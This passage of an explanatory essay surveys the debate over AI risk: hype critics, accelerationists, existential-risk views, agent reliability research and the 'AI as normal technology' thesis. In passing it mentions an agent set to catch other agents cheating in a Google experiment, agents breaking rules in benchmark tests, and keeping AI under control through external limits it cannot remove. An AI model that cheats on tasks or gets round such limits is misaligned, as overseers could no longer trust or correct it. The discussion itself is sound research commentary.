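# Hype critics and accelerationists in the debate over AI risk

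## The two camps and how they formed

The debate over AI risk concerns how much harm artificial intelligence could do, how soon, and what governments and companies should do about it in advance. Two camps in this debate, hype critics and accelerationists, often disagree. Hype critics think that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, that those systems still make mistakes no competent person would make, and that the public should resist the companies' claims until they are shown to be true. Accelerationists think that AI should arrive quickly, or that it will arrive whatever anyone decides, so people who care about the outcome should help build it.

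Hype usually means claims about what AI can do, or will soon do, that go beyond the evidence and attract money, users or political support. A hype critic believes that AI is less capable than its reputation suggests and that resisting exaggerated claims is one way to reduce harm. Much of the critics' evidence consists of brittle failures, in which a system does well on a set of cases but gets a similar one wrong after a change that would not trouble a competent person.

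An accelerationist believes that AI development should go faster and that delay is the greater danger. Many people given this label reject it, and some would accept a slower pace. They belong in the same camp because they make the participation argument, which holds that people who build, fund or use AI can shape it better than those who stand aside. This argument does not depend on believing that speed is good, and it is readily made by the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

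### From the parrots to the manifesto

The critics' best-known phrase comes from a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The paper is about large language models, the programs trained on huge amounts of text that now run chatbots such as ChatGPT. According to the summary in Morris's *VET* (2026), a framework for sorting opinions about AI, such a model produces fluent text by statistical means and gives an illusion of knowledge without any understanding. Gebru had co-led Google's AI ethics team. Google dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever larger language models, according to Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, and she then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a nonprofit.

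Followers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, treat faster technological growth as a moral aim. Gebru called them "absolutely bonkers". The movement began partly as a joke. Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (2024) recounts that a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022 as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". The name parodies effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the means available and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophe. In a live audio conversation in March 2023, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, Jezos said that the founders had wanted to troll the altruists a bit. But he and bayeslord had also written a serious text in July 2022, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which describes life as matter that rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings and presents the movement's principles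 as resting on thermodynamics.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, point out that some of the objections came from researchers who work on the harms of AI and thought the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from damage the industry was already doing. A one-sentence statement later that year asked governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, took the opposite position in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, where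 he describes technology as the solution to every material problem and regulators as an obstacle to it.

The letter and the statement drew public attention to a third group. Existential-risk advocates hold that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they often want development slowed or stopped. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks disaster is nearly certain if anyone builds a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, has given estimates from 10% to 50%. Not everyone who signed the statement thinks this way. Morris notes that some may only have wanted to tell policymakers that the risk was above zero.

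Hype critics and accelerationists both disagree with advocates of a halt to AI development, but on different grounds. Accelerationists mostly accept that very powerful AI is coming but deny that this is a reason to halt development. Hype critics tend to agree with the advocates that companies need binding rules, but doubt that the AI those advocates fear is coming. Any two of the three groups can therefore agree, depending on whether the subject is capability, regulation or extinction.

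### The quarrel over the skeptics

In December 2024 the journalist Casey Newton tried to divide AI's critics into two camps in *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, an essay for his newsletter, Platformer. The essay came out of a conference in Berkeley where he had met many people who work on AI or study its safety. He wrote that these insiders believe AI "is real and dangerous", while outside critics, who post on social networks and write newsletters, believe it "is fake and sucks". As evidence against the outsiders, he cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that technology companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025, and a list of uses ranging from detecting tuberculosis to preserving endangered languages. He argued that the skeptics were focusing on AI's weakest abilities while practitioners were extending its strongest ones.

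Newton's chief example was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus replied that the choice was false because a stupid machine can also be dangerous. For example, a system that can't tell fact from falsehood is very useful to propagandists. He considers language models "wildly overrated" and wrote that he would bet a lot that they are running into diminishing returns, but not "the entire species". He does expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all tasks, though not soon and not from language models alone. He wants substantive regulation and a global treaty, with work on the treaty starting now because treaties tend to take a decade.

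Marcus has the better argument about how to classify views of AI. How well a system works and how much harm it does are separate questions, and Newton's labels cover only two of the possible combinations of answers. Newton's figures for users and spending do little to settle the matter, because hype also attracts users and money. Karpf's *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate* states the position Newton left out: "AI is real, but the hype is manufactured." Newton conceded that Marcus does not quite say that AI is fake, but he fairly complained that readers who do think so rely on Marcus's credentials.

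In *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, the educator Benjamin Riley gave a fuller answer, listing nine kinds of skeptic and warning that the list was incomplete. They include cognitive scientists such as Melanie Mitchell, who study what language models cannot do and often believe that other methods could do it; skeptics of AI in art and in schools; a "DAIR wing" around Gebru and Bender; a "Princeton school" around the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor; and Marcus, in a category of his own. Only the "neo-Luddite wing", which includes the journalist Ed Zitron and the writers of the site Pivot to AI, came close to Newton's description. When Riley pressed Newton for names other than Marcus, he gave Zitron and the Pivot to AI writers. A writer at Disconnect proudly accepted the label "Luddite". According to Marcus in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Newton still thought his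 own framing was fair.

Hype critics disagree about how AI should be developed and used. Marcus wants money and research to move towards hybrid systems, in which language models are one tool among several. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the term "artificial intelligence" as misleading, prefer "synthetic text-extruding machines", and discourage people from using chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor like many uses of AI and expect its effects to be large but to take decades.

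### Builders who do not agree either

By 2025 the quarrel had reached what Read, in *the ai backlash backlash*, called the early stages of a backlash against the anti-AI backlash. Every party also published its case at length that year: Bender and Hanna in *The AI Con*, Narayanan and Kapoor in the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the investor Reid Hoffman, with Greg Beato, in *Superagency*. The new US administration issued an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, interpreted as a shift towards accelerationist and nationalist policy.

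The builders want quite different things. The founders of e/acc distrust any central steering; in the 2023 audio conversation they recalled bonding over the wish to feed the "techno-capital machine" rather than give control to "a few hall monitors". Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, answered with "d/acc", a variant that favours defensive technologies. Hoffman accepts regulation if it is based on experience with products in use, and thinks wide access is the way to get better products. Anthropic, the frontier laboratory that makes the Claude models, fits the word "accelerationist" worst. It belongs with the builders only through the participation argument, and an e/acc follower could reasonably count it among the "hall monitors". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and the next year published *Machines of Loving Grace*,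 an essay on how much good AI could do. In 2026 the company held back a model, Mythos, because it could find large numbers of critical security flaws in software.

Morris ran into the same difficulty in June 2026. She sorts public talk about AI into four narratives: Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy. They differ in whether the speaker thinks AI is good or bad, how well the speaker thinks it works, and how fast the speaker expects it to advance. Amodei appears under Hype for his essay and under Doom for his signature. Morris cites a 2024 work by Narayanan and Kapoor under Denial and uses their 2025 essay to represent Normalcy. She places Bender, Hanna and Marcus under Denial, and objects that such critics call AI ineffective while warning that it is spreading too fast. Marcus had already answered that objection in 2024, since people can adopt a bad tool quickly. Her other objection is harder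 to answer. By 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at some companies and contributing new results in mathematics. A critic who says AI offers nothing of value has to account for that, though few of the critics named here say so.

### Three maps of the debate

Oldenburg and Papyshev chose one manifesto-like text for each of three groups: MIRI's *The Problem* for existential-risk advocates, Andreessen's manifesto for accelerationists, and DAIR's research philosophy for critical scholars of AI. They compared the future each text describes, the people and values it favors, the role it gives science and technology, and the room it leaves for human choice. On the last point, they found determinism in all three. MIRI's writers expect catastrophe unless states intervene, Andreessen expects prosperity but only through free markets, and DAIR's researchers expect inequality to harden unless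 communities resist.

This is a loose sense of determinism. Someone who says that a house will burn down unless the neighbours fetch water does not think the loss is inevitable, and DAIR, as Riley quotes it, holds that "AI is not inevitable". Oldenburg and Papyshev also set out to study how the three groups construct AI's future as inevitable, so it is less surprising that they found inevitability. The larger problem is that three texts cannot represent three movements, and the two researchers themselves call their work a snapshot. DAIR's document is about how an institute wants to conduct its research, so the sample leaves out the argument from brittle failures, which is most of Marcus's case. If the researchers had read *Superagency* instead of the manifesto, they would have found the accelerationists in favour of some regulation.

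Hoffman sorts people into four groups, which a November 2025 review of *Superagency* defines. Doomers believe that in the worst case a superintelligence with the wrong goals might destroy humanity. Gloomers think that this worry distracts from nearer harms such as job losses, disinformation and bias. Zoomers expect the gains to far exceed the risks, and bloomers expect progress if people develop the technology mindfully. Hoffman is a bloomer, and his scheme favors his own group by giving it the only definition that almost any reasonable person would accept. The essay on Schneier on Security instead quotes him among the moguls who invest in young AI companies and fight the growing push for regulation. The groups also overlap, because a bloomer can believe everything in the definition of a doomer, as Anthropic's leaders more or less do. The scheme doesn't address whether the technology works,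 so a critic who thinks that language models are a dead end has to be classed as a gloomer, which leaves out the reason for their pessimism.

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact point where opposing arguments diverge. They studied 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast* released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions from guests' remarks on AI, along with the premises behind them, including unspoken ones. The models labeled each premise as a present fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value. They then paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic, even if the speakers had never met, and searched for claims that could not both be true. Finally, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a root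 one.

On extinction, 7,526 of 9,182 pairs truly contradicted each other. If people disagreed in proportion to what they talked about, present facts would have made up 38.6% of the root disagreements, but they made up only 19.0%. Causal claims made up 40.1%, compared with an expected 28.6%, and forecasts made up 25.7%, compared with 10.7%. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether anyone could recover from a catastrophic failure. The dispute about jobs followed a similar pattern, with forecasts alone accounting for nearly half of the root disagreements. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in the dispute about AI companions, but the sample was too small to be sure.

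Koçak and colleagues' map draws on by far the most material of the three, and it is the only one published with an account of how it was checked. Two human reviewers read 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, though they checked only the extraction, not the later judgment of where two arguments conflict. However, the guests were all invited by one host, and sorting them into optimists and pessimists erases the distinction between hype critics and accelerationists. Ten speakers argued for optimism about extinction on the grounds that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. A critic who thinks AI is overhyped would therefore count as an optimist on that question, as would an accelerationist who expects superintelligence and looks forward to it.

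The finding that the two sides seldom disagree about present facts may not apply to the dispute between critics and builders. Newton and Marcus, for example, disagreed about systems that anyone could have tested at the time. Newton reported that GPT-4 correctly answered the prompts Marcus had used to expose failures in earlier models. Marcus replied that the published examples were presumably in the training data by then, and that none of the underlying weaknesses had been "remotely robustly solved".

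## The critics' case from brittle failures and slow adoption

Marcus's reply to Newton depends on the distinction between passing a test and having the ability it was meant to measure. A test covers only some of the cases a system might meet, and those cases usually resemble the training data. A system can therefore score well by learning any pattern that correlates with the right answers in both. For example, a program meant to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels could do so by detecting grass or sand, and nobody would notice until someone showed it a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Hype critics think that much of AI's apparent intelligence comes from such shortcuts, and that its failures are hard to foresee because users do not know which shortcut a system has learned.

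### Why good scores can mislead

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, generalize well only to cases that resemble their training examples. He thinks more training data leaves fewer cases unfamiliar but does not remove the weakness. He also holds that language models lack a dependable model of the world, meaning a record of what exists in a situation that the system can consult and update. In one of his examples, a language model can recite the rules of chess and then attempt an illegal move mid-game, because it keeps no reliable record of the board.

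This is why GPT-4's success on his old prompts did not impress him. If the weakness lies in the method, developers can fix every published example without fixing the cause, so a fair test needs new, unpublished variants. But the account does not show how often unfamiliar cases arise in ordinary work, or how serious the consequences are. A system that generalizes poorly but was trained on an enormous amount of data might still handle nearly all the work an office gives it.

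*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) placed brittleness in a longer history of AI "springs", periods of optimism and investment, and "winters", when both dried up. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1980s companies invested in expert systems, which applied rules written by human specialists. The systems failed in new situations because the specialists had left out the common sense they used without noticing. When Mitchell received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on job applications.

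Mitchell traces the repeated overconfidence to four mistaken assumptions. One is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another is that whatever is hard for people must be hard for machines. Computers mastered chess long ago, but walking down a crowded sidewalk, which people do with almost no thought, is very difficult for a robot. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the board game Go as one of the most challenging domains, and Mitchell asks for whom it is challenging. She borrows Marcus's counterexample of charades, which requires acting, language and a sense of what other people are thinking.

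The words researchers use can also mislead them. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about colleagues who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then assumed it understood something. He suggested they call it G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone. Mitchell extends his complaint to the names of tests. When programs beat the human score on a test with "reading comprehension" in its name, journalists reported that computers were getting better than people at reading, although the test covered only a narrow version of the skill and allowed shortcuts. The last assumption on her list, which nearly all AI research takes for granted, is that intelligence can exist without a body.

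Mitchell was writing in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and her point about hard and easy tasks has held up better than her argument from failed predictions. A history of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust the next one, but it can't show that the next one is false. Her list of things that come relatively easily to machines included complex mathematical problems, so the recent results in mathematics that count against some critics fit her view quite well. Those results are weak evidence about tasks that people find trivial.

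### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that developers and buyers often fail to catch brittleness before a system goes into use. One of their examples is Michigan's MIDAS system, which falsely flagged over 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the people flagged, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

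"The Fallacy of AI Functionality", by Raji and her co-authors, criticizes the habit of assuming that a deployed system works and going straight to asking whether it is fair, explainable or open to abuse. Auditors of hiring software, for example, usually check whether the program selects people from protected groups at a rate at least 80% of that for others, but they rarely check whether it can identify good employees. The paper finds the same assumption in the fear that people will lose control of a highly competent AI, because that fear presupposes that the industry can build systems that carry out whatever goal it sets them.

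The assumption also affects policy. A regulator has to weigh the benefits of a working product against its harms. There is much less to weigh when the product doesn't work, and ordinary consumer protection law may be enough. The US Federal Trade Commission can already act against misleading product claims without proving that the seller intended to deceive anyone.

To find out how AI products fail, the group started with a database of over 800 incidents that journalists had helped compile. They kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a failure of the technology had reportedly caused harm, and identified ten types of failure in four categories.

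| Group | Type of failure | Documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible: the data have no plausible connection to what the system predicts | In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced that they could infer criminality from a person's face |
| | Practically impossible: nobody has the data that the task requires | IBM used synthetic patients in place of real ones for a cancer system, which then gave "unsafe and incorrect" treatment advice |
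| Engineering | Design: the developers chose the wrong aims or trade-offs | A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating in English exams and classed 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid; the government began cancelling visas |
| | Implementation: a reasonable plan, badly carried out | Idaho calculated disability assistance with a formula whose developers had discarded two-thirds of the records because of errors |
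| | Missing safety features | A wave of the hand could accidentally switch off a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide detector |
| Deployment | Robustness: conditions differ from those in development | Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
| | Adversarial attack: someone sets out to fool the system | People found that 3D-printed masks could fool face detection |
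| | Unanticipated interaction: people use the system in ways its designers did not plan for | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches |
| Communication | Falsified or overstated abilities | ScaleFactor advertised AI that would replace accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work |
| | Misrepresented abilities: the seller promotes a use for which the product is unreliable | Amazon promoted facial recognition to police with confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, then said that police should use 95% or 99% |

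The researchers selected incidents in which something had gone wrong, so the database cannot show what share of AI products fail. Most of the cases also involve older, single-purpose systems, so they are indirect evidence about modern chatbots. But better models would fix only some of these failures. A stronger language model might answer the question about seizures correctly, but it could not recover information that the data never contained or stop a company from recommending the wrong setting to the police.

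The taxonomy has since entered discussions of general-purpose AI. An expert panel included a taxonomy in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) and warned that people rely too much on a system when they misunderstand what it can do. It also noted that some failures appear only in realistic use. Even informative tests before release are therefore not enough to establish that a product works.

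### How errors compound

Many of the systems in the table make one judgment at a time. Companies now also sell agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by browsing the web, running code or changing records. Even a small error rate at each step can do a lot of damage over a long task.

If an agent has probability p of getting each step right, and a task has n independent steps that must all succeed, the agent's chance of completing the task is pⁿ. With 99% success per step, an agent completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. With 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time. The chance of completion falls to one half after about 69 steps at the lower rate and about 693 at the higher one, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Critics can use the formula to show how inadequate 99%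 is for long tasks, while optimists can use it to show how much a small improvement helps.

Independence means that the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what happened at the others, which is unlikely to be true of real agents. If an agent fails at every step of one hundred-step task in a hundred and does the rest perfectly, it averages 99% per step and completes 99% of its tasks. If it instead makes exactly one error in every task, it still averages 99% per step but completes none. A 99% average per step is therefore compatible with any completion rate from 0% to 99%, and the 37% figure only illustrates the case where errors are independent.

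The formula also treats every error as final. People usually finish their work despite making mistakes, because they notice and correct them. If an agent, or other software checking its work, catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand stays wrong. Success over 100 steps then rises from 37% to about 90%, or to about 61% if only half of the errors are repaired. But checking takes time, and some errors, such as deleting the only copy of a file, cannot be undone. Someone or something also has to notice the error. Programmers can often run a test that fails when the code is wrong, but a false statement in a legal brief produces no such signal.

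In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the claim with three colleagues in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*. They pointed out that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google did not report how many attempts the project had taken. Google had released neither the prompt nor the code, and it did not report checking whether the agents had copied one of the student operating systems available online.

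Even so, they accepted that the experiment was further evidence that agents can work on some kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. Google's setup included two forms of error correction: software that restarted stuck agents and an agent that looked for cheating. Compounding errors make long tasks more expensive, but the arithmetic does not prove that agents can't do them.

### Reliability as a separate measurement

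How much error correction can help depends on how regularly an agent fails and whether its failures are recognizable. Researchers can measure both. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and offers twelve measures to cover them. It draws on fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not judge a system by its average success alone.

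Consistency means that an agent gives the same result when it repeats a task under the same conditions. The researchers ran each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, it scores (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, while one that succeeds three times out of five scores 0.04. Other measures track how much the agent's actions and costs vary from run to run. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. To test this, the researchers rephrased the instructions, changed the format of the data, and gave tools a 20% chance of failing.

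An agent is predictable if its stated confidence helps a user decide when to trust it. It is well calibrated if, for example, it succeeds in 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports higher confidence for the tasks it got right than for those it got wrong. An agent can do one without the other. If it succeeds 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but a user can't tell from its reports which answers to check.

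The safety score falls as an agent breaks rules more often or more seriously. The group reported it separately and based the overall reliability score on the other three scores, because an average would hide rare disasters.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA, from which they used 165 tasks, tests a general assistant on work such as finding information on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent can change bookings and issue refunds.

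Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved considerably but overall reliability only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled broken tools and rearranged data well, but many still did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Critics mean this kind of failure when they call models brittle, although the newest models had improved modestly.

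Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination, an agent's ability to separate its failures from its successes, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Poor discrimination limits error correction because the agent gives little indication of where to look for mistakes. Recent models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

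The study supports the critics, but its two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and memory, and a better scaffold might produce more reliable agents. Benchmarks can also contain errors. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the researchers used only the other 26. Agents were better calibrated on these, which suggests that some of their apparent overconfidence had come from wrong answer keys.

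A robustness measure designed to be independent of accuracy can also hide differences that users care about. An agent whose accuracy falls from 90% to 81% after a change gets the same robustness score as one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18%, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on how much it does alone. An agent that succeeds in 90% of cases and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but unacceptable if nobody does. This helps explain why coding assistants spread widely despite their errors. It also suggests that organizations will be slow to adopt agents for work that is hard to check.

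### AI as normal technology

Slow adoption is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay that Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. The title is meant to describe today's AI as a tool that people can control, and to predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and take decades to transform the economy. It is also a prescription that governments should treat AI as they have treated other powerful technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic policies meant to contain a superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined.

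The prediction rests on a distinction between three processes. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion is the spread of the products through firms and institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. In early adoption, individuals learn to use a product, for example to make simple apps. In adaptation, organizations and laws change to allow fuller use of it.

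Each stage has its own limits on speed. Passing the bar exam does not show that a model would be useful in a law firm, because lawyers' daily work differs from answering exam questions. Where mistakes can injure people, as in hospitals, safety requirements slow adoption further. Adaptation can take longest. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and they took decades to redesign their buildings and their workers' jobs around electricity.

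Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI will have gradual effects does not depend on brittle failures. They could keep it even if language models became dependable, whereas Marcus would have to revise his view of the models. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they write that the effects will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". They add that readers who became more sympathetic to their essay after GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. They also reject the label of AI skeptics.

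Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of superintelligence by splitting intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Their essay uses this distinction to rebut the idea that advanced AI would make human labor superfluous, in a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). A very capable system has little power if people restrict what it can reach, just as a brilliant accountant cannot empty a bank account without the password. Narayanan and Kapoor want many of these limits to lie outside the AI system, so that it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

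They also argue that biology does not fix the level of human ability, because people become more able as their tools improve. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people with simple software at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The second prediction does not cover persuasion in general.

In their guide, they write that controlling AI does not seem "particularly hard", even if it does not share human goals. That seems too confident, because capability and power tend to grow together in practice. A company gives an agent access to its systems because the agent is capable. Its competitors then have a reason to do the same, and external limits work only as long as people are willing to keep them.

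### Resilience or restriction

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. The alternative they reject is nonproliferation, which means restricting who can build or obtain the most capable AI. According to the summary in Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay recommends four kinds of resilience measure:

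- protecting democratic institutions and civil society
- building the technical and political capacity that defenses require
- taking steps that would help however AI develops
- taking steps that would help if AI remains under human control

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's account of AI's slow effect on jobs but not their view of its risks. He pointed to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and argued that AI develops dangerous abilities its makers do not foresee. He concluded that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

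These critics argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the basic techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license models, restrict open ones, and keep tightening the rules as the technology improved. These controls could all fail if someone found a much cheaper way to train a model.

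Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent for resilience is software security. Tools that find flaws far faster than a person can have been freely available for years. Attackers could use them, but defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, so the tools became part of the standard defense. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan favor measures at the later steps an attacker must take, such as screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

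Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption does not protect against misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganize a company before causing harm. They also expect a difficult transition for poorly defended places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. Resilience would require many agencies to work together, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. This strengthens Thompson's case, because if governments are unlikely to build resilience in time, restricting a few companies may be the only measure they can carry out quickly, even if it gains only a few months. Kapoor and Narayanan see some value in such a delay, provided that defenders use it to prepare.

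A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that their argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws against the present harms of generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

### Whether electricity is the right comparison

Other critics think Narayanan and Kapoor chose the wrong precedents. Prospect's introduction to *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025), by the scholar Ethan Zuckerman, called AI far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too weak a comparison. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved into work that relied more on their brains, but it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced brain power too.

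*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response by oliviahelens, suggests that the original essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. When the response also appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, a reader said it repeated an earlier reply by the blogger Scott Alexander. The author acknowledged the overlap but thought it useful to see some of the same points made with another year of evidence.

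One reason to doubt the comparison is that AI might speed up its own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign a factory, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, teach employees to use it, and draft the paperwork a regulator requires. If this kind of work accounts for much of the delay between invention and widespread use, the delay should shrink as AI improves. New companies could also organize themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that are slow to change.

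In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that diffusion has probably become slightly faster, because companies can now release a new ability to hundreds of millions of people at once. But having access to an ability doesn't mean people use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Similarly, a survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

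Narayanan and Kapoor also think that AI usually speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back. In law, for example, faster drafting may only lead both sides to write more documents. This is a better reply than the usage figures to the objection that adoption will accelerate as AI becomes able to do more of the work of adoption. Data from 2024 and 2025 can show that adoption began slowly, but not that it will stay slow.

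The guide also describes the thesis as "almost tautological", because its core claim is only that AI has effects when people deploy it and that people can influence how they deploy it. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy within five years could agree with that. The prediction that the transformation will take decades is a much stronger claim, and it holds only if the obstacles to diffusion remain as AI improves.

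Alexander sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as the central disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better technical design cannot remove obstacles that lie outside the technology. This is convincing for obstacles such as a law that requires a doctor to approve a prescription, but less convincing for a shortage of people who know how to fit AI into a business, because a more capable AI could supply that knowledge itself. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

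## The critics' case against hype as a source of power

Some critics object to hype because it helps companies raise money, replace staff, and obtain land, electricity and government contracts. Claims about AI can have these effects whether they are exaggerated or accurate, so better AI would challenge these critics less than it would Marcus, or Narayanan and Kapoor, who might have to revise their views.

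### One name for many technologies

These critics start by objecting to the name "artificial intelligence." In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. He and his three co-authors wanted to work on programming languages, neural networks, computational complexity and machines that improve themselves. They needed a label to tie these topics together for the funder and set them apart from cybernetics, the neighboring field led by Norbert Wiener. Bender therefore considers the term to have been marketing from its first use.

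People now apply the term "artificial intelligence" to programs that predict the shape of proteins, match faces, play chess, recommend films and generate text. Grouping these programs suggests that one flexible technology does all these things, so success in one area makes claims about another easier to believe. Bender and Hanna, in *The AI Con* (2025), argue that people who think the same intelligence drives their photo editor and a chatbot are more likely to let software decide who gets social benefits. They prefer the word "automation" because it leads people to ask what a system automates. They distinguish five kinds: making decisions about people, classifying things, recommending things, transcribing or translating, and generating text or images.

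Use of the label "AI" has also risen and fallen with funding. Funders cut back after critical reports in the United States in 1966 and Britain in 1973. Bender points out that during such cutbacks researchers continued to work on speech, images and theorem proving, often without calling it AI. According to Bender and Hanna, companies that sold machine translation or automatic transcription also avoided the term until deep learning became practical in the 2010s and investors returned.

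This history shows that the name helps sell products, but not that the products have nothing in common. Bender writes that they are all separate, purpose-built systems, even if some share components. That is true of a protein-folding program and a police face search, but less true of recent chatbots, since a single one can translate, summarize, write code and make pictures. Even so, the shared name encourages people to wrongly take a good chatbot as evidence that a program for predicting crime works.

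### Labor and public services

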